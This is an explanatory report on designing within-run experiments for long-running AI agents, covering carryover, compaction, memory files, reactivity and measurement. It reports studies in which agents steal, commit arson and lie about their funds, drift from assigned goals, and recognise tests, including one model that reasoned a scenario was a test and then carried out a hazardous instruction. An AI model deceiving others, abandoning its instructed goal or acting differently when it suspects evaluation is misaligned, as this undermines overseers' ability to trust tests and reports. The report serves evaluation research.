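# How to Schedule Probes and Conditions in Experiments on Long-Running AI Agents

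## Why experiment inside a single long run?

A long-running AI agent uses a language model to work for hours, days or weeks with little human input. It reads files, runs programs, sends messages and decides what to do next. Researchers study such agents over long runs because some behaviour appears late, for example when an agent loses track of an instruction or picks up a habit from other agents. They can start a new agent for each condition they want to compare, or keep one agent running and change its conditions along the way.

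A run is one continuous history of an agent (or group of agents) from start to stop, including its context, files and surroundings. A coding agent that starts on Monday and stops on Friday has had one run. A condition is a setting being compared that holds for part of a run, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before anything else) that urges caution. A probe is a question, task or staged situation that the experimenter introduces during a run to measure the agent, such as a planted email that asks for a password to see whether the agent complies. An in-line probe stays in the agent's history, where it may affect later behaviour. A side-branch probe goes to a copy of the agent, which the experimenter discards while the original carries on. Researchers who study the internals of models also use "probe" to mean an activation probe, which is a reading of a model's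 internal activations.

### The parts of a long-running agent

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a model together with its harness, the surrounding software that chooses what text reaches the model, what tools the model may use and whether it continues or stops. Tools are the actions available to the model, such as searching the web or editing a file. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with through its tools, including people and other agents.

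*Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, describes a system that keeps an append-only log of everything that happened, called a session, outside both the harness and the sandbox where the model's code runs. The log is also separate from the model's context window, so an experimenter can have a complete record of a week's work while the context window holds only a small part of it at any given moment.

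What the model can see depends on how the harness handles a filling context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes three methods. Compaction replaces the whole working context with a shorter summary, from which the agent continues. The summary covers user messages, the model's own reasoning, tool results and any earlier summaries, and it loses detail by design. Tool-result clearing replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. Memory files are notes that the agent writes to outside storage and reads back later. In Anthropic's interface, compaction starts by default when the context reaches 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Because the trigger is the amount of text, an agent reading long documents will compact more often than one waiting for a slow program to finish.

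Repeated compaction can erase an instruction. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles 50 interactions a day and is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. A rare detail like that may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. Du presents this as a plausible scenario rather than a measurement, though he says it mirrors problems reported in deployed assistants.

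### Separate runs and their spread

A major advantage of giving each condition its own runs is that nothing done under one condition can affect the other. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this, putting every run in its own container. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one.

Six pairings of agent and model each ran 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. In comparisons using three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

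In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that runs with identical setups often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Small differences then grew into different approaches to the problem. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model pick its most probable next token every time, did not eliminate the variation. Neither of their harnesses used compaction, so the study does not show how much further a series of summaries would drive two runs apart.

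Scores on longer office tasks can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one model, Qwen, scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes the gap to path dependence, meaning that an early step changes what is possible later. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three attempts at the same task, so an experimenter cannot assume the size of the spread in advance.

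Repeating runs takes a lot of agent time when each run lasts a week. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling their agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. That estimate is specific to their task, but if comparing two conditions on a seven-day agent needed even 39 runs of each, it would take 78 weeks of agent time.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when runs are long and few. It reports on five copies of a simulated town, built by the start-up Emergence AI, that ran in parallel for 15 days. Each copy held ten agents with assigned roles, such as resource strategist or conflict mediator. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for voting, paying, stealing and burning down buildings. They lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. All five copies started with the same roles, resources and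 rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. In each of four copies, one model drove all ten agents. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 0 |
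| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |

The crime totals count successful punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's own web account, *Emergence World*. For the mixed world, the web account gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The two documents may use different counting methods or describe different repeats of the same set-up, but neither explains the difference.

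Each row comes from a single world. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied but the broad outcome was the same each time. They report one representative run per condition and give neither the number of repeats nor the spread. Each world had ten agents, but statistically it is closer to one observation than to ten, because the agents traded, talked and fought with one another, and an early theft could alter the behaviour of all of them.

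If the broad outcomes did recur in every repeat, luck is a poor explanation for a contrast of 0 against 683 crimes. But other things varied along with the model. Each model ran with its vendor's default temperature and context-window settings, and the prompt told each agent which model powered it. Each agent in the single-model worlds also had nine neighbours running the same model, which could turn a slight tendency into a feud. The design can therefore support a claim about how ten agents on this model, with these settings, tend to fare together, but not about how much of the result comes from the model alone.

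Finer comparisons are even weaker. The Grok world had 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini world had 683 in fifteen. Both rates are roughly 46 a day, so the totals differ mostly because the Gemini agents survived longer. The GPT-5-mini world had almost no crimes partly because its population died within a week. The Claude world had no crimes as the table defines them, but it had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases, mostly of agents claiming to have no money while the ledger showed credits in their accounts.

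The mixed world is harder to interpret because it ties models to roles. Two of its Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, while the third, Anchor, committed three. All three ran on the same model in the same town, so the difference came from something else, whether their roles or the course of events. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime depends on the model and not the role, because the same "risk researcher" broke the rules in 0.07 percent of actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6 percent when it ran on Grok. But those two figures come from different worlds with different neighbours.

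A similar doubt applies to Grok's violation rate, which fell from 4.6 percent among other Grok agents to 0.4 percent in the mixed world. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that better-behaved neighbours restrained Grok. But the higher rate comes entirely from the first four days of a run, while the mixed world ran for fifteen days, so timing may account for some of the drop.

The paper is inconsistent about what its results can show. It defines the crime measure so that a high count is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", but its limitations section disclaims both model rankings and causal claims about models. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article on the study, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, ranks the models in its headline despite that disclaimer. The limitations section is more convincing. More worlds per condition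 and a published spread between repeats would have helped support the stronger claims.

### Comparing conditions within one run

Suppose the operators had instead taken a single town and swapped the model behind all ten agents on day eight. The buildings, laws and history would have been the same before and after the switch, so differences between towns could not have confused the comparison. But the new model would have inherited the diaries, debts and grudges that the agents had built up under the old one.

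A little notation makes the exchange precise. Let *a* and *b* be the average scores under conditions A and B, and let *r* stand for whatever makes a particular run score high or low throughout. With one run per condition, measured over the same days, the experimenter observes

(*a* − *b*) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂) + noise.

With both conditions in one run, A first, the run's own peculiarity cancels and other terms appear:

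(*a* − *b*) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − *c* + noise.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the effects of measuring early and late in the run, and *c* is the lasting effect of A on the score under B. Averaging over more runs shrinks *r*₁ − *r*₂ towards zero, but it does not reduce *p*₁ − *p*₂ or *c* if A always comes first, so even a hundred such runs would give a very precise but wrong estimate. Also, *r* cancels only approximately within a run. If a run goes badly from day three, the days after differ from the days before, so comparing two neighbouring stretches is fairer than comparing two distant ones.

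How large *c* can grow depends on how much the agent keeps. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) contrasts agents that reset after every task, for which the past is irrelevant, with agents whose behaviour depends on what they have accumulated. The paper's list of what accumulates includes memories, open commitments, permissions, credentials and actions already taken in the outside world. Restoring the original prompt resets very little of this.

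Comparison within a run therefore suits conditions that take effect quickly and can be undone, such as the wording of an instruction or access to a tool. It works poorly for Emergence World's main outcome, because a population that has died out cannot be tested with another model. Separate runs remain the only direct way to test how an agent ends up after two weeks under one condition, however expensive they are.

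### A seven-day example

From here on, this report compares the designs using a hypothetical study with invented numbers. An agent looks after a company's shared files for seven days. It compacts its context about every six hours, or about 28 times in the week, and does a clean-up job every night. On the first day it receives a standing rule to ask for approval before deleting any file. The experimenter wants to know which of two instructions in the system prompt works better. Instruction A states the rule, and instruction B also gives the reason for it. The measure is the share of occasions when the rule applies that the agent obeys it, in both its ordinary work and staged requests to tidy a folder.

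The simplest plan is to run the agent under condition A for the first half of the week and condition B for the second, with a staged request at regular intervals. This plan can go wrong in several ways.

Carryover is any effect of an earlier probe or condition on behaviour measured later. For example, an agent might copy the rule into its memory file under condition A. The file would remain after the switch to condition B, so the experimenter could wrongly attribute to B obedience that A produced.

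A period effect is a change in a measurement caused by when in the run it is taken, regardless of the condition. By day six, the rule may survive only as a phrase in a summary of summaries, so the agent obeys it less often, and the drop is wrongly attributed to B because B came second. Anthropic describes a real effect of this kind in a post on harness design, where models begin wrapping up their work early as they approach what they take to be their context limit. The cause can also be outside the agent, since the company that hosts a model may change the software behind it during the run.

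An order effect is a difference in results caused by the order of probes or conditions. For example, a study has an order effect if condition A beats condition B by ten points when A goes first, but the two tie when B goes first. Carryover and period effects can each produce an order effect, so the order effect alone does not reveal its cause.

Aliasing is the false slow pattern that appears when someone samples a cycle too rarely or too regularly. Suppose an agent's obedience dips after each compaction and recovers before the next, in an exact six-hour cycle. Staged requests every six hours would always hit the same point in the cycle, so the results would look steady. If the requests came every six and a half hours, each would land half an hour later in the cycle than the last, and twelve requests would cover the whole cycle. The plotted results would then show obedience falling and recovering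 over 78 hours, instead of the actual six.

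## How does an earlier probe or condition go on affecting an agent?

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same throughout a run. An earlier probe or condition can therefore affect later behaviour only by leaving something behind for the model to read or act on, which it can do in five main places.

| Channel | What persists | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
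| Text in the context | The exact words of the probe or condition, and the agent's replies | Until compaction or clearing | Deleting the text or starting a new context |
| Compaction summary | A shorter and possibly altered account | Until a later summary drops it | Editing the summary or restoring an older one |
| Notes and memory files | Whatever the agent wrote down | Until someone edits or deletes the file | Restoring the files from a saved copy |
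| Environment | Deleted files, sent emails, spent money | Until someone reverses the change | Restoring a saved copy, though some actions cannot be undone |
| Other agents | Their own contexts, notes and expectations | As long as any of them keeps a record | Resetting all of them together |

One probe can go on affecting an agent through several channels. In the seven-day example, a staged request to tidy a folder could leave an exchange in the context, a line in the next summary, a note about the folder, and fewer files in the folder itself.

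### Why a half-life is a poor model

Medical trials that give each patient two drugs in turn usually leave a gap between them so that the body can clear the first. This works for many drugs because the body removes a roughly constant fraction every hour, so about 3 percent of the drug remains after five half-lives.

Text from an earlier probe or condition stays in an agent's context until something removes it, such as compaction, deletion or a reset. If the agent sits idle for six hours while a program runs, the model then receives the same earlier text as it would have after six minutes. A file can remain after all of these kinds of removal, unless the reset covers files too.

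### Earlier answers in the context

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how a series of earlier answers shifts a model's later judgments. The name stands for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments". Across 84,088 calls, 12 models from five providers answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy.

Temkit gave a model each of 63 test items, first with no history and then after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions with the answers already filled in. In one version of the history, 90 percent of the answers were "yes", in another 90 percent were "no", and in a third the two were equally common. Temkit ran each combination ten times.

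Judgments shifted by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. The study did not test fewer than 5 turns, so one earlier answer might have been enough to cause it. Histories of mostly "no" answers moved judgments about 1.5 times as far as histories of mostly "yes" answers. In 15.3 percent of the combinations, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without any history.

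The paper is less reliable on the direction of the shift, because its abstract doesn't match its scores. The abstract describes models moving towards whichever answer dominated the history. But as the paper defines its scores, the chance of "no" fell by an average of 11.3 points after mostly-"no" histories and 10.1 points after balanced ones, and the chance of "yes" rose by 5.3 points after mostly-"yes" ones. All three kinds of history therefore made "yes" more likely, and the mostly-"no" histories did so the most.

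The paper's examples match its formula but not its abstract. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time it saw them without earlier turns, and accepted them every time after ten turns of mostly "no" answers. The five-point figure is the average of the three scores, so shifts in the same direction partly cancel out. Counted as movement towards "yes", the shifts average about nine points. The study is therefore better evidence that earlier turns change later answers than that they shift them in a particular direction.

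The content of the history mattered more than simply having one. In a follow-up with two models on code review, Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Another follow-up placed five biased turns at the start, at the end, or at points throughout a 50-turn history, and found about the same shift each time. The other 45 turns were balanced judgments, which by themselves shifted the same two models about as much. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the five biased turns from that of the rest, and doesn't show that old turns count as much as recent ones.

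Temkit also had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation, so that their own answers became the history. When the order mixed items that deserved "yes" with items that deserved "no", the answers did not drift significantly from the first position to the last, though a test with only 21 positions could have missed a moderate drift. Overall, the answers still differed from those the models gave without a history. Balancing the order may stop carryover from building up, but it did not remove it.

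These were short judgments by models that had no tools and could write at most 100 tokens. An agent that reasons at length before acting and then sees the results might respond quite differently to its past.

### Earlier mistakes in the context

Reasoning did make a difference in a study of how models respond to their own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured how often it answered correctly on turn 100.

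The models did worse the more errors their history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong.

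Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more to get the task right than to continue the existing pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to those turns. Deleting old turns helped the other models too, but only the latest total matters in this task, so deletion removes little that the model needs. An agent halfway through a week's work usually needs more of its history.

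Failing one probe can make an agent worse at the next. If condition A produces many errors on Monday, condition B may start on Tuesday with those errors in the agent's history.

### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also carry over a whole way of working from its history. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, meaning an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, they used the system prompt to instruct the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first for a limited time. They then tested whether it would return to its main goal.

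The four models, all from 2024, drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly, even after 64 simulated quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

Distance might have caused the drift, since a longer history puts more text between the instruction and the next decision. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower, except on one measure for one model. The old instruction kept most of its effect after a long stretch of meaningless text, which is another reason not to expect a probe's effect to fade just because other text has followed it.

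Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. This time the main goal was profit, and stakeholders sent emails pressing the agent to care about the environment instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models held to the profit goal almost perfectly, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

The researchers then took a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each of the other models continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the emails in their own runs, continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

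All of these continuations started from the same drifted history, so its details may have influenced the result. The effect was much weaker in a second setting, where the agent ranked patients in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first. There, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over.

Another of their experiments closely resembles switching conditions within a run. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal but kept the history. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the thinking version of Claude usually succeeded.

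After the switch, the emails also contained arguments for profit instead, so the history may not be the only cause. Even so, replacing instruction A with instruction B in the seven-day example might not be enough to make the agent work under B, because its context would still contain many examples of how it behaved under A.

### What compaction does to a trace

Compaction may delete a probe, keep it or distort it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from agents doing coding and web research. In one, an agent was checking three candidate names, and the summary left out the correct one, which the agent never recovered. In another, an agent was told to remove calls to a function from one file only. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by doing so.

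Omissions made up about 90 percent of the failures studied. On the coding tasks, 88 percent of errors visibly affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. But an error can show only when the agent needs the missing or altered fact. If a summary on Tuesday changes "I asked for approval" to "the user gave approval", the mistake could stay hidden until the next staged request on Thursday.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recent events still influence an agent once they are part of a summary. At many decision points in an agent's work in simulated phone and web applications, the researchers sampled 24 possible next actions under several versions of the history and compared them with the actions the agent would choose with its full history. They scored the difference from 0, where the two sets of choices match,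 to 1, where they do not overlap.

| Treatment of the recent turns | Difference from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Included in the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

All three versions included a summary of the older history, which is why even the first result differs from zero. Summarising the recent turns gave a result roughly 40 percent of the way from leaving them out to keeping them word for word, so compaction weakened their influence but did not eliminate it. These figures come from one model, MiniMax-M3, doing ordinary work on one benchmark, rather than from probes.

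Compaction by itself also disturbs an agent's behaviour. Min and colleagues restored the same situation many times and let the agent continue with either its recent history or the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed about 11 more times per hundred, and the agent then repeated more of its earlier work. An experimenter who switched conditions just after a compaction could mistake this disturbance for an effect of the new condition.

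Compressing an agent's history can make it fail a task it would otherwise complete. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. It completed the task 56.7 percent of the time on average, and 68.5 percent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

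Lost information may not explain the whole drop. The agent had only as many actions as the original run had needed from that point, so even a small detour might have made it fail. Still, some summaries in the failed runs were misleading because they presented a tentative idea as an established fact. This was more common when the agent gave up or finished too early than when it ran out of actions. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was more likely to repeat work it had already done.

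These results suggest that the comparison with a drug works better if time is counted in compactions rather than hours. If each compaction had a 90 percent chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail would have about a 48 percent chance of surviving seven compactions and a 5 percent chance of surviving all 28 in the seven-day example. Real summaries are unlikely to be this regular. A detail listed under "standing rules" may be copied forward every time, while a passing remark may be dropped at the first compaction.

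The chance that the approval rule survives in the summary can also depend on the condition. Instruction B gives a reason for the rule, so the agent may discuss it more and the summary may be more likely to include it. The two conditions would then leave different amounts of carryover. The carryover gap is the difference between the two conditions' average carryover, and it can bias a comparison even when the experimenter tries both orders.

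### Notes and memory files

Compaction can remove a probe from an agent's context, but it leaves the agent's memory files unchanged. A probe removed on Tuesday can therefore return to the context on Friday if the agent opens a note about it, whereas a drug does not return once a patient's body has cleared it.

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether notes can carry the effects of a condition to a new agent. Their agents summarised technical documents for a simulated manager. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents and put the other half through five or six rounds of revision, rejecting adequate work without saying what was wrong. Across 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the agents given repeated revisions expressed slightly less faith in the fairness of the system in a questionnaire afterwards, a shift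 of about 2 to 5 percent of the scale.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked each agent to write "a brief note for a future instance of yourself". New agents received these notes and then did only the easy version of the work. Those with notes from agents that had done the repetitive work still expressed more critical views on average.

The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described what the work had been like. In one, Gemini told the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Removing this kind of carryover means restoring the files to their earlier state, because a search for suspicious sentences, such as political opinions, can easily miss it.

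Hall and Nguyen describe the follow-up as preliminary. It measured answers to a questionnaire, but did not measure how well or how honestly the new agents worked. The researchers also asked the agents to write the notes and invited them to record whatever they had noticed or realised. An agent that keeps a memory file for its job might write more about file names and deadlines and less about its treatment.

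### Changes to the environment

Clearing an agent's context does not return it to where it started, because the environment can preserve the effects of its earlier work. In the coding part of *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues had the agent continue with only the task and the partly edited code, without its history or a summary. When the context was cleared three quarters of the way through, the agent solved 71.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.6 percent when the code was returned to its original state.

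In the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, an earlier condition affected a later measurement. Many models that took over a drifted history, in which the goal had changed partway through, put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The drift score counted the whole portfolio, so it stayed high partly because of purchases another model had made. A score based only on new purchases would have been lower for these models. Leaving the inherited stocks unsold was still a failure, because the system prompt explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

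A probe can also change what later probes can measure. If the experimenter asks the agent to tidy a folder on Monday and it deletes old files, it will have fewer to delete when it gets the same request on Wednesday, and may appear more careful than it is. The experimenter can restore the folder from a saved copy, but cannot recall an email the agent has sent to a customer.

### Other agents

When several agents work together, each keeps its own context and notes and compacts them at different times, so resetting one agent leaves the others' records in place. In the simulated towns of Emergence World, for example, an agent whose memory had been wiped would still have had neighbours who remembered being robbed by it. They might have refused to trade with it, and the old condition would then have affected the agent again.

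The closest evidence is inherited goal drift, in which one model's behaviour changed after it received another's history. That was a complete handover, whereas agents working side by side send messages that usually contain only part of what they have done, so the effect might be weaker. Those messages can also keep arriving after the experimenter has cleared one agent's context, so resetting the whole group is safer.

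## Does asking the question change the answer?

Reactivity is a change in the thing being measured caused by measuring it. A probe can distort its own answer in this way, whereas carryover is a probe's effect on what the agent does afterward. Suppose the experimenter in the seven-day example asks the agent on day five whether it still follows the approval rule. Because the question mentions the rule, the agent may say yes even if its latest summary had dropped it. The experimenter would then record obedience that didn't exist before the question. If the agent keeps asking for approval all afternoon because the exchange is still in its context, that is carryover. Asking a copy of the agent instead would prevent this carryover, but the question could still change the copy's answer.

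### What a rating question does to a model

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured reactivity by reading models' activations before and after a question. They used eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user.

The researchers tracked four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the activation probe for wellbeing, they had a model answer the same 20 neutral questions when told to be happy and when told to be sad, then found a direction in its activations that separated the two sets of answers. The probe's reading is how far the activations lie along that direction. When the researchers pushed the activations along each direction, another model usually judged the resulting text to be happier, more interested and so on, so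 the readings track something in how the models write.

After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and to output only the number. They then removed the question and the rating from the conversation, which separated reactivity, the question's immediate effect, from carryover into later turns. To measure the immediate effect, they compared the reading at the start of the model's answer with the reading at the start of its next ordinary reply, which responded to the user's real message.

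The question about emotions moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, measured against the usual spread of readings without the question. A neutral question about the length of the last reply also moved it by a median of 3.1, so the effect did not depend on mentioning emotions. All the questions shared one format and required a bare number as the answer, whereas the user's real messages were chatty, so the jump may come from the sudden change of task. An unrelated request that did not ask for a rating would have helped to test this.

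The ratings mostly tracked the state after the question. Across all 32 combinations of model and state, the reading before the question explained 1.0 percent of the variance in the ratings, and the reading after it explained 8.4 percent. Among the combinations with a significant positive link, the figures were 2.0 and 13.6 percent, but selecting for significance inflates both. Part of the increase from the earlier reading to the later one may also be trivial, because the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating and may partly represent the number itself.

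Another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers shifted the activations of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model only before the question, the rating barely changed for three of the four states. Shifting them from the question onwards had at least 68 percent of the effect of shifting them throughout.

Between the first turn and the tenth, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the readings taken before the question fell. An experimenter who plotted only the ratings would have missed the fall.

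### From small models to frontier agents

Outside researchers can usually read activations only in models with public weights, and the most capable agents run on closed models. Martorell and Bianchi also used compressed versions of their models and did not let them reason before answering. An agent that reasons at length might review its history before giving a rating.

The shift caused by the question shrank as models grew, by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in the Llama family and 0.11 in the Gemma family. These trends are based on three and four models, respectively, so extending them to a frontier agent would be guesswork. The link between the rating and the model's state before the question did not strengthen with size in either family.

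The effect may also depend on the subject of the question. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which asking a model for its confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely changed its answer probabilities.

A shift of 3.1 standard deviations in activations does not show whether, or how much, behaviour changed, such as how many files an agent wrongly deleted. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour in 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen 235B. Each model filled in a questionnaire about how it intended to act, then did a task that tested the behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

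For sycophancy, which the task measured as giving in to social pressure, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation and −0.07 when they were measured in separate ones. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two set-ups, but sycophantic behaviour was not. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between sycophantic behaviour in one set-up and in the other was −0.96, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. Having the questionnaire in the context seems to have changed what the model did next, an effect known as carryover.

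Behaviour on a test of implicit bias hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the set-ups. Asking a question therefore disturbs some behaviours more than others. It is unclear whether obedience to an approval rule is more like sycophancy or implicit bias in this respect, so an experimenter would have to test it.

### People who answer prompts all day

Psychologists who prompt people by phone several times a day face a similar problem. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reports with motion sensor data. For seven days, 315 adults wore the sensor on the thigh and answered five prompts a day about how long they had been active or sitting. The original study had randomly assigned them to report on either the previous 120 minutes or the previous 5.

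With 120-minute recall, people overstated their activity by 15.2 minutes per hour on the first day, 11.9 on the fourth and 13.6 on the last. The sensor readings stayed fairly stable, so the change was mainly in the reporting. With 5-minute recall, the overstatement was larger, at around 20 minutes per hour, but showed no significant trend. A large constant error distorts comparisons between days less than a smaller error that drifts. Everyone in the study received prompts and wore a sensor, so the study cannot show whether monitoring raised activity from the start.

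An agent's log can serve as the sensor. It contains the agent's actual requests for approval, whereas an agent asked how often it has sought approval since yesterday may have to reconstruct the answer from a summary.

In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) randomly assigned 313 students to receive three or nine prompts a day for a week. Students became slightly more certain of their moods over the week, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but the increase did not differ significantly between the groups. The students' moods showed no overall trend.

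This is weaker evidence against an effect of frequency than it looks. Both groups answered the questions about certainty only three times a day, and the extra prompts covered mood, personality and the current situation. The study also had no group without prompts, so the rise could be reactivity to as few as three prompts a day, or it could have happened anyway.

A much longer study also found no effect. Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues (2023), in *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment*, followed 132 people in a weight-loss programme for a year. Participants answered an average of 1,062 randomly timed prompts, which came one, two or four times a day. The number of prompts they answered was not significantly linked to changes in their restraint, overeating or hunger scores. But everyone also recorded their food, exercise and weight daily, so a few extra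 prompts may have added little.

Other studies did find changes. Toledo and colleagues describe one in which women at raised risk of heart disease took about 796 extra steps on the first day of a ten-day study. Ottenstein and colleagues list one study in which alcohol use rose and two in which it did not. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies with 454 people and about 146,000 prompts. In the second half of a study, people's answers varied less and fell closer to their own most common answer. No device measured their fatigue and stress directly, so those states may have become steadier, or people may have been answering carelessly.

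These null results offer only limited reassurance about agents, because an agent's context can keep a prompt word for word long after a person would have forgotten it. The human studies are more useful for designing experiments, especially for seeing what researchers can miss without an unprompted group or an independent measure.

### When the agent recognises a test

A probe can also distort an answer by looking like a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark, gave models hazardous tasks either as a single message or as robot control, where the model acted step by step and saw the results. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-message episodes and 6 percent of robot-control episodes. Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent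 of the others.

Suspicion may not have caused that difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test and then carried out the instruction anyway.

Realistic work does not remove the problem. In the simulated office of *Trilemma* (2026), 90 of 350 agents (26 percent) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. That figure comes from different models and a different counting method, so it is not evidence that offices arouse more suspicion than robots.

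Repeated probes may make an agent more likely to recognize that it is being tested. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, gave chatbots with assigned personalities a series of test questions in one continuous conversation. The chatbots showed more signs of recognizing the test as the conversation went on. One called the questions a "lightning round" and later guessed that the test was about whether its advice changed between scenarios. The researchers call these observations illustrative, since they asked each chatbot each question only once, and the later questions may have looked more like tests. They now use a new session for every question.

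An agent may register a test without mentioning it, so its silence is poor evidence that a probe went unnoticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that activation readings could separate benchmark questions from ordinary user messages in six open models. Yet a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to a set of honesty test questions. The readings may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, so they do not prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

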